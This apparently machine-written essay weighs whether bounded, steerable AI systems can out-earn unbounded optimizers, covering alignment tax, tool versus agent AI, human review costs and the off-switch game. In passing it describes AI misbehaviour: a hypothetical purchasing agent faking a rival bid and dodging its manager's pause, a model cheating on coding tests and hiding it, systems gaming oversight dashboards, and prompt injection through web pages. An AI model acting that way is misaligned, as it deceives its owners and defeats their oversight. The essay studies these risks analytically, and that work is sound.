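# Whether bounded, steerable AI systems can compete economically with unbounded optimizers

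## What the question means: bounded, steerable and competitive

A bounded, steerable AI system works within set limits and accepts correction from its owner, while an unbounded optimizer pursues a goal by whatever means work best. People who study AI safety and economics disagree about which design earns more. Some hold that every limit costs money, so competition will push firms towards systems that nobody can steer. Others expect bounded systems to earn as much or more, because owners can rely on them and avoid large losses. Bounded systems may spread without help if they make money, but they will need laws or subsidies to survive if they lose it.

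A bounded system has limits on the tasks it takes on, the resources it uses, the time span it works over or the effects it may have. A steerable system can be redirected, corrected or stopped by its owner while it works. An unbounded optimizer pursues an open-ended goal by whatever means score best, with no built-in limit on scope, resources or effects.

### From tool to optimizer

A bakery chain might start with a purchasing system that only ranks suppliers' quotes for flour, butter and packaging, while the purchasing manager places the orders. This is tool AI, which advises or assists a person who acts.

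Next the chain lets the system place orders itself, which makes it agent AI, a system that chooses and carries out actions. It is still tightly bounded. It may buy only flour and packaging (task), spend up to $5,000 an order and $60,000 a month (resources), order no more than the chain will use within thirty days (time span), and deal only with approved suppliers (effects). The chain can loosen any one of these limits and keep the rest, for example by allowing year-long contracts without raising the spending cap.

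Suppose it drops them all. The system now has the company bank account and one instruction, to make the cost per loaf as low as possible from now on. Cost per loaf is a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what the owner wants, which is presumably a profitable bakery with customers who come back. The system needs no malice to buy worse flour, pay the mills months late, or invent a rival bid to get a lower price, because each of these lowers the cost per loaf. The same is true of avoiding the manager's attempt to pause it, if the pause would raise the cost per loaf.

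A system's steerability depends on more than how much authority it has. A trading program that deals in one company's shares for an hour a day is narrow in every respect, yet it can place thousands of orders before anyone can shut it off. A general assistant may help with tax forms, poetry and plumbing, and its user can still redirect it with a sentence. The bakery's ranking tool becomes hard to steer in practice if the manager stops reading the quotes and approves whichever one ranks first.

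A narrow system also need not be weak. In *Domain-limited optimization*, the research group Dovetail proposes that a system could optimize arbitrarily strongly within one domain and leave the rest of the world alone. It compares this to electricity, which carries dangerous amounts of energy but stays in the wires because engineers understand the physics. Dovetail offers the idea as a hypothesis, hopes that systems theory will supply a proper definition, and notes that some systems may stay within their domain only for a while.

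Limits can also sit outside the model. If the bank refuses any payment above $5,000, the system has a spending limit even if the model has none. A model can also have wide abilities and still keep to the scope its owner sets. OpenAI tested this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and recording whether they went beyond the target they had authority to touch. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. So a general-purpose model can stay within bounds, at least in tests. How much an owner can rely on a 0% result depends on the number of runs. For example, 300 clean runs are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

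### Competing on performance, cost and date

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least about as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready before its rivals or not long after.

The same limit can move cost, performance and deployment time in different directions. If the bakery's manager must approve every order, her wages add to the system's cost. Performance may rise because she catches mistakes, or fall because she is slow and sometimes wrong. The chain might also be able to start using the system months earlier than one with full control of the bank account, which would need far more testing first.

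Which kind of competitiveness matters most depends on how AI develops. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system that passes some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses in this scenario if it finishes 100 days late. In another, AI agents spread through the world economy over several decades and no single actor dominates. A 100-day delay hardly matters there, and the designs with the best mix of performance and cost win.

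Kokotajlo also briefly assessed something close to a bounded system, a design modified to avoid having a big impact on the world. He thought it cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive. He suspected its performance would hold up in the gradual economic scenario but fail badly in a struggle between world powers, because an adviser to a head of state has to have an impact to be useful. He labelled these judgments as guesses, but they suggest that whether bounded systems can compete depends on what they are competing at.

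### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. The reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. According to the page, real cases probably fall in between.

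Machine learning researchers often use a narrower definition. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the tax is a difference between two test scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

Here θ_pre is the model before safety training, θ_safe is the model afterwards, and Φ is the score on a general set of tests D. A positive difference means that safety training lowered the score. The formula measures only performance, so it leaves out the manager's wages and a six-month delay. It also compares the model with an earlier version of itself rather than with the other products a buyer could choose.

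Researchers disagree about whether the tax must be positive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss, stating that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. Some evidence supports this view, including an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more general ability the safer it became. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies in this area measure different aspects of the trade-off under particular training and testing conditions, and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That is the better starting point here, because whether the tax is always positive should be settled by experiment rather than by definition.

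The size of the tax affects what developers do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and barely reduce general capability. Its own technique adds synthetic data to the existing training mix and needs no new algorithm. In a race, delay can be the largest part of the tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who have reason to skip safety work because each fears the other will reach advanced AI first. In the same model, though, safety testing helps determine whether the finished system is valuable or ruinous, so the tax is partly insurance against a ruinous outcome.

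The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax: firms and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. Both assume the tax is positive. People who expect bounded, steerable systems to win in the market make the stronger claim that the tax is often zero or negative once an owner counts all the costs and benefits.

### Whose return, and over how long

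Whether that claim holds depends on which gains and losses are counted. Private return is what a system's owner gains, while social return is what everyone gains after subtracting harm to others. A tail loss is a rare loss large enough to outweigh many ordinary gains.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a bounded purchasing system saves the bakery chain $1 million a year. An unbounded one saves $1.3 million, but each year it has a 2% chance of causing a $20 million loss, say through a fraudulent contract or a batch of contaminated flour. If the chain is worth $10 million, that loss would bankrupt it, and its creditors and customers would bear the remaining $10 million.

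| Measure (millions of dollars a year) | Bounded | Unbounded | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in an ordinary year | 1.0 | 1.3 | Unbounded |
| Average return if the owner pays the whole loss | 1.0 | 0.9 | Bounded |
| Average return if the owner can lose only 10 million | 1.0 | 1.1 | Unbounded |
| Average social return | 1.0 | 0.9 | Bounded |

The lead changes hands at every row, and nothing about the two systems has changed. Measured in an ordinary year, the alignment tax is 0.3 million. Measured as an average with full liability, it is minus 0.1 million. (The last row is generous to both systems, because it treats every dollar saved as a gain to society. Money squeezed out of a mill by a false bid only moves from one pocket to another.)

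Timing can change the ranking again. If the bounded system arrives six months late, it starts half a million behind. At an average advantage of 0.1 million a year, it needs five years to catch up, even if its owner pays for everything.

The example also shows why firms may draw the wrong conclusion from experience. About 82% of firms that run the unbounded system for ten years will not suffer the big loss in that time, and every year they will report better results than their cautious rivals. In market selection, profitable firms grow and others copy them, while unprofitable firms disappear. If this process works on reported profits, it will favour the unbounded system for a good while, even where that system does worse on average. Loss records would also take a long time to show which system is better. For a fully liable owner, the unbounded system is the better bet at a 1% annual chance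 of the loss and the worse one at 2%, but a hundred firm-years of data would contain, on average, one loss in the first case and two in the second.

### What high capability adds

So far we have assumed that the manager can competently check the system. That assumption is harder to defend as the system becomes more capable, because it may know more than the manager and work far faster.

Suppose she reviews 1,000 orders a month. She stops 15 bad ones, saving $4,000 each, and wrongly blocks 10 good ones, which costs $1,000 each. Her time costs another $10,000, so the review saves the chain a net $40,000 a month. A later version of the system makes so few mistakes that she catches only one a month. Her time and wrong blocks still cost $20,000, so the review now loses $16,000 a month. The crossover point is the capability level, somewhere between these two versions, at which human correction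 starts to cost an owner more than it saves.

Rare, large losses shift that point. If her review would also prevent the 20-million-dollar loss, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, that protection is worth about 33,000 dollars a month to an owner who would bear the whole loss, and the review pays for itself again. But she can prevent the loss only if she recognises the order that would cause it, which becomes less likely the more the system knows that she doesn't. Researchers have formally modelled this trade-off between a machine's knowledge and a person's veto.

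Estimates of current AI capability depend partly on how it is measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, added to its chart in August 2025, a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was getting harder still. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*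 (2026), the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

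METR explains that a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person with little background on the project. It does not mean that a model can run alone for 16 hours, or that it can do any job a person does in that time. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, but a manager who checks each step loses much of that advantage. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

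Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on ordinary office work, using real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index. Models are getting better at judgment, however. Newsroom America reports that at designing new AI evaluations, newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. The crossover point may therefore come at different times for different parts of one job, earlier for comparing flour prices than for deciding whether a new supplier is honest.

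Failures also cluster by task. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks near the limit of its ability, and it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who learns which tasks fall in which group can set the system's limits to match and lose little. Rare failures are harder to measure. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability but not at 99%, because an accurate figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The bakery's owner, worried about a loss that comes once in fifty years, would need figures for reliability well above 99%.

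## The arguments on each side

In October 2025 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, talked with plex, a pseudonymous researcher who has worked in AI safety for about a decade. Tang wants communities to run their own AI stewards, each looking after only one community. plex liked most of the plan but doubted that a steward would stay within its limits once it became powerful, and feared that some group would build an unbounded system anyway. According to SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), Tang replied that this would worry her less if everybody knew that steerable, bounded systems can offer better returns. Unbounded systems would then lose their investors, she said, and building one would look as irresponsible as making Freon.

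Plex answered that unbounded systems produce "much larger economic returns", and that a company will make more profit the less bounded its AI systems are. Plex says this holds even for a system so capable that it kills everyone, which would still be more profitable "in some sense". Capital and influence therefore flow towards unbounded optimizers.

Tang pointed out that most AI systems that deliver economic value today need some steerability and some limits. plex granted that people like to keep control, up to a point, but expected many to ask a system for a billion-dollar company and leave it to work on its own. These claims are compatible, because Tang was describing products on sale in 2025 and plex was describing where competition leads as systems improve. Neither gave figures. Tang had conceded earlier that a maximizing agent beats a satisficing one (an agent that settles for a good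 enough result) "by default", so her hope that bounded systems can compete depends on changing that default.

Tang also had a political reason to want safety to be profitable. She compared costly precautions to a proposal, made before September 11th, to reinforce aircraft cabin doors. If it had worked, nothing would have happened, and voters and shareholders soon tire of paying for that. She has kept to her position since, and in a conversation on archive.tw (2026) she described training bounded systems to build bridges between communities without trying to optimize an abstract metric.

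At least one large developer says it has a similar preference. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls containment necessary for systems that keep improving themselves, and Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, wrote that the goal was not superintelligence "at any cost". plex expects many manufacturers to make such statements without acting on them, and doubts that the statements will stop anyone from building an unbounded system that outcompetes the rest. They are also weak evidence about how profitable bounded systems would be.

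### Tools and agents

The modern case for tool AI comes largely from Holden Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell when he made it in the early 2010s. He argued that tools and agents both calculate which action would score best, but a tool such as Google Maps only displays the answer. Because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he thought a very intelligent system could be extraordinarily useful as a tool, and far safer than as an agent.

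The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents in the market because customers want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions would rather just be there, and a tip about a share price that lasts a few microseconds is useless to a person who has to read it first. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn and how to think.

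There is a short proof that agents are at least as good. An agent can always decline to act and merely give advice, in which case it performs exactly as a tool would. Where action helps, it does better. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) is how well a course of action π serves the goal, then

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi) \quad \text{whenever } T \subseteq A$$

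Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

The gain from choosing what to learn can be large. Suppose the bakery chain wants to find the lowest of 1,000 oven settings at which the crust burns. A tool that learns from a log of past bakes, at settings the bakers chose, may need about a thousand bakes to find the exact setting. An agent that picks its own tests can start in the middle, see whether the crust burns, discard half the settings and repeat. It needs only ten bakes, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 settings to one. In toy problems like this, the number of examples required for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

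Gwern argues that models do better at every level of machine learning when they make their own choices, including which parts of an input to attend to, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to study next and even how to design their successors. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, much as a tool would. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level. Gwern admits that such systems are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train, but expects their performance advantage to grow as tasks get harder and more valuable.

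Some researchers reply that the two kinds of system specialise rather than compete. In their view, training on a fixed body of text gives a model nearly all of its intelligence, and a small amount of further training turns it into a chatbot or an agent. This described the chatbots of 2023 well. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the results. This shift is closer to what Gwern predicted.

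The proof has a gap that matters more for profits. It applies to every kind of limit, since a system that may spend $10,000 an order can do everything that a system capped at $5,000 can. But it guarantees an improvement only in V, the thing the system optimizes. Removing limits adds options such as the invented rival bid and the contaminated flour. If V is cost per loaf, this can only lower the cost, but it can raise or lower the owner's profit.

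Gwern's evidence about intelligence also weakens the case for tools much more than the case for bounded agents, because a system can choose which examples to study without access to money. The purchasing system with a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers is already an agent, and it can run oven tests as cleverly as an unlimited one. Gwern allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

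*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes that pressure to training as well as the market. In its account, laboratories build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, and models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. The example supports the claim that training for results produces behaviour nobody asked for. It gives less support to the claim that such behaviour is profitable, because a customer who wants working software loses money on a program that only appears to pass its tests.

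### Human review as the slowest step

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, including one hour to review the result. If an AI system does the other nine hours' work 100 times faster and a person still does the review, the task takes 1.09 hours, and the review's share of the time rises from 10% to 92%. If the system also does the review 100 times faster, the task takes 0.1 hours, so replacing the human reviewer makes it almost eleven times faster.

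This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction h of a task stays at human speed and the rest becomes k times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If one hour of a ten-hour task is human review (h = 0.1) and an AI does the rest 100 times faster (k = 100), the whole task gets done 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not push that speed-up above 10 while the hour of review remains. An owner therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the AI gets faster.

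Gwern applies the rule to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which would cripple it against rivals with no overseer. Gwern also expects reviewers to lose practice, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, until they spoil more decisions than they correct. In chess, Gwern argues, human partners went from helping the computer to mostly making mistakes that the opponent's computer could exploit. Overseers under pressure of work may also start approving decisions without checking them, and Gwern sees signs of this among the people who supervise American military drones.

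The cost of the extra hour depends on the business. A bakery whose flour arrives on Thursday gains nothing by placing Monday's order an hour earlier, so skipping the review would save only the reviewer's wages. The owner has to weigh those wages against the losses the reviewer prevents. In high-frequency trading, an hour's delay would cost more than the reviewer's wages.

The calculation also covers only review that holds up the work. A manager who can pause the system, change its instructions or cancel an order within a day adds no delay until she steps in. So a system can be both fast and steerable if she notices trouble in time and can still undo the damage. Both conditions usually hold for a shipment of flour, but neither holds for a thousand share trades a second, where an owner who wants control has to set limits in advance.

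### Tools that recommend becoming agents

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI built as a tool may become an agent even if everyone intends it to remain a tool. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which is smart and possibly able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan is. The plan could also do this indirectly, as a side effect of a complicated scheme or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

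In the post's comments, one reader objected that people can give a tool a finite task and tell it to stop afterwards. A tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that keeps making them, since that would break the instruction. Armstrong replied that stopping a calculation is different from limiting its effects, because a tool can suggest a plan that creates an agent and then stop as instructed. Another reader expected future tools to grow out of earlier generations that never turned themselves into agents, and complained that the scenario was too vague to assess. Armstrong partly agreed, saying that he could construct a toy example in which the argument holds, but that finding out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

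An everyday version of the argument requires no superhuman planning. If the bakery asks its ranking tool how to cut the cost of purchasing, a sensible answer is to let the software place the orders and free the manager for other work, and she may well agree. One commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", and market pressure would probably work in this way. But the agent in this example only buys flour and packaging up to a limit. Unless the goal is open-ended, Armstrong's argument doesn't show that the best plan also removes the limit.

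### Whether limits last, and whether anyone can see them

plex thinks they will not last. In the SayIt transcript, plex calls boundedness "an unstable property", on the grounds that a reasonably powerful system with some say in its own design will tend to think more clearly and gain more influence. Both are useful for almost any purpose. Limits can also disappear by accident. plex gives the example of using a future Claude 7 to build Claude 8 and losing, somewhere in the process, part of what made Claude 7 friendly. Small losses add up over many generations. If each new version had a 95% chance of keeping a given limit intact, the limit would have a 60% chance of surviving ten versions.

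People who favour bounded systems have a partial answer, which is that influence is useful for almost any purpose only if there is time to use it. A purchasing system that plans thirty days ahead gains nothing from power it could exercise only next year. But a short horizon does not remove the problem, because a person who might interfere with a thirty-day plan is an obstacle to it now. It also does not stop an owner from lengthening the horizon after finding that sixty-day plans save more money.

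plex thinks that owners will do this all the time. Boundedness is a spectrum in plex's account, and those who move further towards strong, unbounded optimization are more likely to win. Each step is convenient and looks harmless, and nobody plans the result. plex thinks the whole process could take as little as a few years. Hiding one's position on the spectrum is also much cheaper than detecting someone else's, so firms that promise restraint cannot easily check on one another.

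Tang proposed public dashboards measuring things people care about, such as polarization, to make any drift away from human preferences visible. But plex thought that while these might help for a good while, capable systems would eventually learn to produce good readings as things got worse. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once someone optimizes for it.

Some limits are easier to verify than plex allows. A bank can quickly confirm that payments above $5,000 will be refused, though it is much harder to confirm that a model has no inclination to get around the refusal. The concealment argument also depends on which systems are more profitable. A firm has reason to abandon its limits in secret only if unbounded systems earn more, in which case it collects the extra profit while its rivals keep their promises. If concealment is easy, plex's outcome would come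 sooner and be harder to prevent, but that is no reason to think that unbounded systems are more profitable.

### Limits that create value

In early 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that capability is not a single quantity and that some limits on it make a system worth paying for. A language model trained only on internet text can produce almost any kind of writing, including a great deal that no customer wants. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This greatly narrows the range of text it will produce, but a far larger share of that text is useful. Customers buy the restricted model because they will often give up some generality for reliability.

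Other limits cost nothing because they remove abilities nobody would buy. In the classic story of an AI system that turns the universe into paperclips, the system kills everyone so that it can make more paperclips over billions of years. No business today has any use for a system that plans that far ahead, so limiting it to a much shorter horizon would carry almost no alignment tax.

However, commercial pressure to extend a system's planning horizon applies well short of a billion years. Better planning is valuable on every timescale from minutes to years, so a firm may gain from each small extension, such as from one month to two, even if going far enough would eventually lose it money. Millidge's example of instruction training also concerns how a model behaves rather than how much it may do. An owner would want a model to follow instructions well before giving it control of the company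 bank account, so useful limits on a model's output may lead owners to relax the limits on its authority.

Millidge also argued that a small tax rules out a product only where competition is fierce. He expected a few cautious technology giants to settle into "a cosy and slow oligopoly", but nearly four years later that has not happened. His point about the demand for reliability has held up better, since it depends on what customers want and not on how many firms are competing.

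The instruction to create a billion-dollar company remains a hard case for Millidge's side, because the agent's owner might want it to make money by any means. Even if nothing goes wrong, such an agent could be worth a great deal to its owner while adding little to the economy, if much of its income came from outmanoeuvring other people for money they already had.

### Expensive safeguards for a few tasks

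The usual objection to costly safety measures is that a competitor will leave them out and charge less. This assumes that the owner pays for them on every task. If dangerous tasks are rare, the owner can reserve the expensive treatment for those. With a fraction f of tasks costing m times as much as normal, the total cost becomes

$$1 + f(m - 1)$$

times what it was. If 1% of tasks cost 20 times as much, the total rises by 19%. If one task in a thousand costs 100 times as much, it rises by about 10%.

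The money could pay for several independent checks, a slower model that has gone through much more testing, or a person's time. Reserving human review for a few tasks also reduces the average delay from the slowest step. If the AI does the ten-hour task and the ordinary review in 0.1 hours, adding an hour of human review to one task in a hundred raises the average time to only 0.11 hours, although the task that gets the review still has to wait for it.

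Companies already let only a few employees move money out of the company's account, and everyone else sends a request to one of them. A firm can arrange AI work similarly, so that anything dangerous has to pass through a narrow, well-guarded point.

It is hard to know which tasks are dangerous. If the owner must flag 10% of tasks instead of 1% to catch nearly all the dangerous ones, the same safeguards raise the total cost by 190%, and a competitor who leaves them out regains a large advantage. Some dangers also arise only from several tasks combined. A hundred harmless-looking contracts may together commit the bakery to one supplier for ten years, and a system could deliberately split up its work to avoid scrutiny. The approach will probably work best where the harmful step is easy to spot, such as a large payment or the deletion of a database.

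### Permission to act

An agent that can do a job may still not get to do it. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) lists five hurdles in order of difficulty, of which only the first two are technical. The owner must be able to explain the task, and the agent must try to do it. The agent must then succeed when other people and agents respond to what it does, and it must get information and help from people who may prefer to withhold them. Finally, partners, vendors, customers and regulators must permit it to act.

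Bryan imagines an agent that negotiates a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any person could understand. If a human signs it, should she be liable for terms she cannot read? How does the other side know that the agent represents the company it claims to? Until laws and business practices settle such questions, the benefits of agents will lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years. Bryan compares this to farming, where tractors and electric pumps mattered far more than a faster drive to market or a light in the kitchen, but took decades to have their full effect because they required new implements, larger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids.

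Bounded systems may find it easier to do business with other firms, because those firms can check what the systems are authorized to do. A mill can confirm that a bakery's agent may buy up to $5,000 of flour and treat its order as binding. If the agent could promise anything, the mill would have trouble telling which promises the bakery would honour. Banks and insurers have the same reason to prefer agents whose limits they can check.

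Bryan, however, wants firms and governments to loosen the arrangements that hold agents back, so the advantage of narrow mandates could shrink as institutions adapt. That advantage is also smaller in work that involves few outsiders. A company that uses AI to design its own products, or to trade on an exchange that already accepts automated orders, needs much less permission than one that uses AI to sign contracts with strangers. If plex is right about commercial pressure, unbounded systems should appear first in work that needs little permission.

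### Designs that aim to keep capability

So far the limits have mostly restricted systems that would otherwise do more. Some researchers would rather build highly capable systems that have no open-ended goal to begin with.

One proposal is to limit an AI system's capabilities selectively. Proponents treat abilities such as chemistry, programming and persuasion as separate dimensions, and want to build systems whose combination of abilities is enough to deliver most of the benefits people hope for from advanced AI but not enough to cause a catastrophe. Such systems would be very strong in useful abilities and deliberately weak elsewhere. A system that designs drugs, for instance, has little need to understand politics. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can be very powerful in one field and pose no threat outside it.

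The gap may be narrow or missing in the fields where AI would be most valuable. Software engineering, medical research and psychotherapy all require abilities that can do serious harm. The designer also has to understand a field well enough to say what would be dangerous in it, which rules out poorly understood fields such as AI alignment research. The same conditions apply to Dovetail's idea of strong optimization within a single domain. A narrow system must also compete on price with general models whose developers spread the cost of training over every field.

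*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broad AI system without goals. The system, called the Scientist AI, only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so an opinion is recorded as "someone said X" rather than as X. This should teach the predictor to explain what people say without copying their aims. The predictor is disinterested in the sense that its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how the predictions are used. Before the system answers or acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and if the risk is too high, the system withholds the answer.

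Their safety result multiplies two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors that fit the training data equally well. The other is the most that training could increase that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are only for illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small but do not measure them.)

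Bengio and colleagues also address the objection that such a system would lose to its competitors because a competitive AI has to run experiments, ask questions and adapt, which requires an agent. They reply that the whole system can be active even if the predictor is not. The surrounding code can search databases, run programs and gather information, as long as it uses the results to improve the answer to the current question and never to train the predictor to influence the world. They leave the design of a full agent to later work.

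This answers about half of Gwern's argument. The system can look things up and choose what to look up next, which provides much of the gain from active learning. But training the predictor on the results of its own actions would invalidate the safety argument, and that is roughly how AlphaGo went from professional to superhuman play. It is unclear how much performance is lost by forgoing this training, or how much the extra checking would cost. Bengio and colleagues show how a non-agentic predictor could take part in useful work, but they do not compare its price or performance with those of an ordinary agent.

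A different approach divides the work among many limited agents. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose teams in which one agent plans, another writes code, another retrieves information and others monitor and verify. Each agent has its own permissions, and people can read the messages between them. No single agent would have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once, because an agent with all three could follow instructions planted on a web page and send the data to an attacker. Hyland and colleagues point to firms, markets and scientific communities, where limited members achieve together what none could alone.

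Division of labour can also save money, because a small specialist costs less to run than a large general model. But the savings have to exceed the cost of coordination. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a general model costs $1 a step, or $10 in total. Specialists at 40 cents a step would do the job for $4, plus the cost of nine handovers. The total is $5.80 if each handover costs 20 cents, but $10.30 if each costs 70 cents, which is more than the general model.

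Hyland and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks. They expect less general capability per unit of computing power and consider the tradeoff worthwhile. Teams of agents suit work that splits into parallel parts or separate roles, while a single agent may do better at long chains of reasoning where every step depends on the whole context. Open-ended research and complex strategy may not divide well at all. The agent that coordinates the others may also need so much knowledge and authority that it becomes the system the team was meant to replace. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates and having several check one another, which requires more coordination.

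Eric Drexler defended a related vision in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Gwern, who holds the opposite view, describes the report as concluding that narrow systems will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Both agree that agency has benefits, but they disagree about how much of the benefit an owner can get from a collection of limited parts, and how much it would cost.

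### Premises that evidence can test

Some steps in these arguments are necessarily true. Having more options cannot lower the best achievable score, and review takes time. The premises below are claims about how systems, firms and customers behave, and may be true or false. Evidence from today's systems bears on all of them, but only indirectly on plex's prediction about systems far more capable than their owners.

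| Premise | Side it helps if true | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limits raise the owner's profit even after losses | Unbounded | Profits and losses of similar systems under different limits |
| Human reviewers cost more than they save | Unbounded | Errors, delays and wages with and without review |
| Owners loosen limits step by step | Unbounded | Changes in agents' permissions over time |
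| Outsiders cannot cheaply verify limits | Unbounded | Success rates and costs of audits |
| Customers pay more for reliability than for extra freedom of action | Bounded | Prices, sales and contract terms |
| Dangerous tasks are few and recognisable in advance | Bounded | Missed dangers and false alarms when owners screen tasks |
| Useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones | Bounded | Performance after developers remove selected abilities |
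| Predictors and teams of limited agents can match a general agent | Bounded | Results on the same tasks at the same total cost |

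## Decision models: when limits and human correction raise the owner's return

Simple decision models show when a human reviewer saves an owner more than she costs. This depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the reviewer is wrong, what her time costs and how large the losses are.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a system considering an action worth U to a person. The system is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the system off. The system aims to do what is best for her and treats her decision as evidence of what that is.

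If the system decides alone, the best it can achieve on average is E[U] or 0, whichever is higher. If she always judges correctly, good actions go ahead and bad ones don't, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], and

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

When an action could turn out well or badly, waiting for the owner to decide is strictly better, even if the system is almost sure that the action is good. The owner can choose differently in good and bad cases, while the system has to make one choice for both. Under these assumptions, steerability raises the owner's return, so its alignment tax is negative.

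Suppose the bakery's purchasing system finds a bulk deal at an unfamiliar mill. The chain gains $10,000 if the flour is good and loses $20,000 if it is bad, and there is a 30% chance that it is bad. Accepting at once is worth 0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $20,000 = $1,000 on average. Waiting for a manager who always recognises and rejects bad flour would raise the average to $7,000, a gain of $6,000.

Real managers make mistakes and draw salaries. Say she misjudges a fraction e of deals, good and bad alike, and waiting for her costs c. She saves 20 when the deal is bad and she stops it, and loses 10 when it is good and she blocks it. Waiting therefore beats acting when 20p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e is greater than c, which simplifies to

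$$20p - 10e - 10pe > c$$

The table shows the average value of each choice when her time is free.

| Risk of a bad deal | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 5% errors | Wait, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.35 | 4.40 |
| 10% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 8.45 | 6.80 |
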